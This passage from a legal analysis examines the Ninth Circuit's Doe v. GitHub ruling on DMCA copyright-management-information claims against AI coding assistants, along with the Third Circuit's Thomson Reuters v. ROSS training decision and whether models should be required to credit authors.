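CCIA's headline is wrong on this point. Vaughan-Nichols quotes the Ninth Circuit as writing that the programmers' "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." The court did not say whether developers may train models on copyrighted code, or whether they may remove its notices first.

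The mistake is understandable, because the programmers' lawyer emphasised training data at the February hearing. Someone who knew the case only from Eslinger's *9th Circ. Mulls DMCA Claim Against Microsoft And OpenAI* (2026) would have expected a decision about training data.

CCIA makes a better argument, that the ruling protects training indirectly. If every output resembling existing code could lead to a DMCA claim, John Lee writes in CCIA's article, the potential liability "would greatly suppress AI development and usage". A developer might have avoided public code if each uncredited match could cost it $2,500. However, any large liability connected with training could have the same effect, and developers still face several. Lee also concedes that the decision is "not a blanket defense".

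Two weeks later, on September 29, 2026, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, did rule on training. It upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against ROSS Intelligence, a former rival in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). ROSS had used case summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use.

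The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, such as chatbots and coding assistants. A developer could also argue that ROSS built a direct competitor to Westlaw, while a general chatbot does not compete in that way with most of the works it was trained on. But copyright lawyers expect pending AI suits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. For a company deciding whether it can safely train on copyrighted text without permission, the Third Circuit's decision probably matters more than *Doe v. GitHub*, though neither settles the question.

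Anthropic also seems to treat the ruling as limited. The music publishers' suit involves fair use and infringement as well as the DMCA, but the company cited the decision only on the DMCA arguments, according to PayAuthors.

### What can developers still be sued for?

Authors can still sue developers for copyright infringement when a model repeats their work. According to Sandler, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that generating code may be infringement. The court objected to turning "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims", which implies that authors with a good infringement claim can sue for infringement instead.

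For many open-source programmers, this is a poor substitute. They usually have to register their code before suing, and the AI developer can plead fair use. Copyright may also not protect a short function, because it protects expression but not methods. If there are only a few sensible ways to test whether a number is even, nobody can own them. Someone whose whole program appears in a model's output has a much better case, but Copilot's matches were often only a few lines long.

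Programmers can also rely on their licences. O'Brien said that the claim over the licences is still before the trial court, and that nearly all the licences are "unambiguous about the obligation to keep the copyright notice and attribution intact". He is right about the typical wording, but the programmers still have to show that the obligation applies to a model that learned from the code and later produced a few matching lines. The licences were written mostly with people who copy files in mind.

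Breaking an open-source licence can also be copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the author of free software for model railways accused a company of copying his files without the names and notices that the licence required. The Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court applying Ninth Circuit law, held that these requirements were conditions on the permission to copy. A company that ignored them could therefore be copying without permission, even though the software was free.

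Under that reasoning, programmers could sue over missing credits without proving that anyone removed them. The GitHub plaintiffs chose not to allege infringement, but others could. They would then face a fair use defence, and if it succeeded, the developer would not have needed the licence for that copying. The contract claim might survive, but it would not carry statutory damages and so would not be worth much.

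### Should a model be free to leave out the author's name?

The main objection to the ruling is that a model can now reproduce a work word for word, leave out the author's name, and still not violate Section 1202(b). The distinction between removing a copyright header and generating the code without one doesn't help a programmer whose code ends up in someone else's product, because in both cases the person using the code cannot see who wrote it or what the licence requires.

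This objection has some support in the law's history. Congress wanted credits to stay attached to digital copies, and a model that reproduces a file without its header defeats that purpose about as much as a person who deletes the header.

EFF replies that Section 1202(b) never gave authors a general right to be credited, and this is the better reading. The section prohibits particular acts, and the Ninth Circuit wrote that someone who makes a new work without CMI "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". When Congress has wanted to create a right to credit, it has done so explicitly. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, for example, lets the creators of some paintings, sculptures and other visual art claim authorship, but it does not cover books or software.

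The Supreme Court has also declined to find such a right in a statute written for another purpose. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company copied a television series whose copyright had expired, edited it and sold it as its own. The court held that federal trademark law did not require the company to credit the series' creators. *Dastar* did not concern CMI, but the programmers sought a similar duty to name the source of material the defendant had reused.

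The reply is weaker as a defence of the result. EFF worries about people whose work merely resembles an older one, and requiring them to credit it would be unreasonable. It would be more reasonable to require credit from a company whose product reproduces a hundred lines exactly and whose software can detect the match.

The Ninth Circuit's rule also draws an odd distinction between developers. Suppose one company deletes every copyright notice from its training data, while another leaves the notices in but trains its model not to print them. Both models give users the same code without credits. The first company may have removed CMI from existing copies, and could be liable if the other requirements are met. The second seems to have a good defence, although it may have been just as determined to keep the credits from its users.

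A duty to give credit would have its own problems, however. A model might credit a common function to the wrong person, or to one of hundreds who had copied it from elsewhere. Because Section 1202(a) punishes false CMI only if the defendant intended to help or hide infringement, the people wrongly credited or left out would often have no remedy under that section either. A duty limited to long, exact matches with an identifiable source would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would be a new rule with its own definitions and exceptions, which Congress would be better placed than a court to write.
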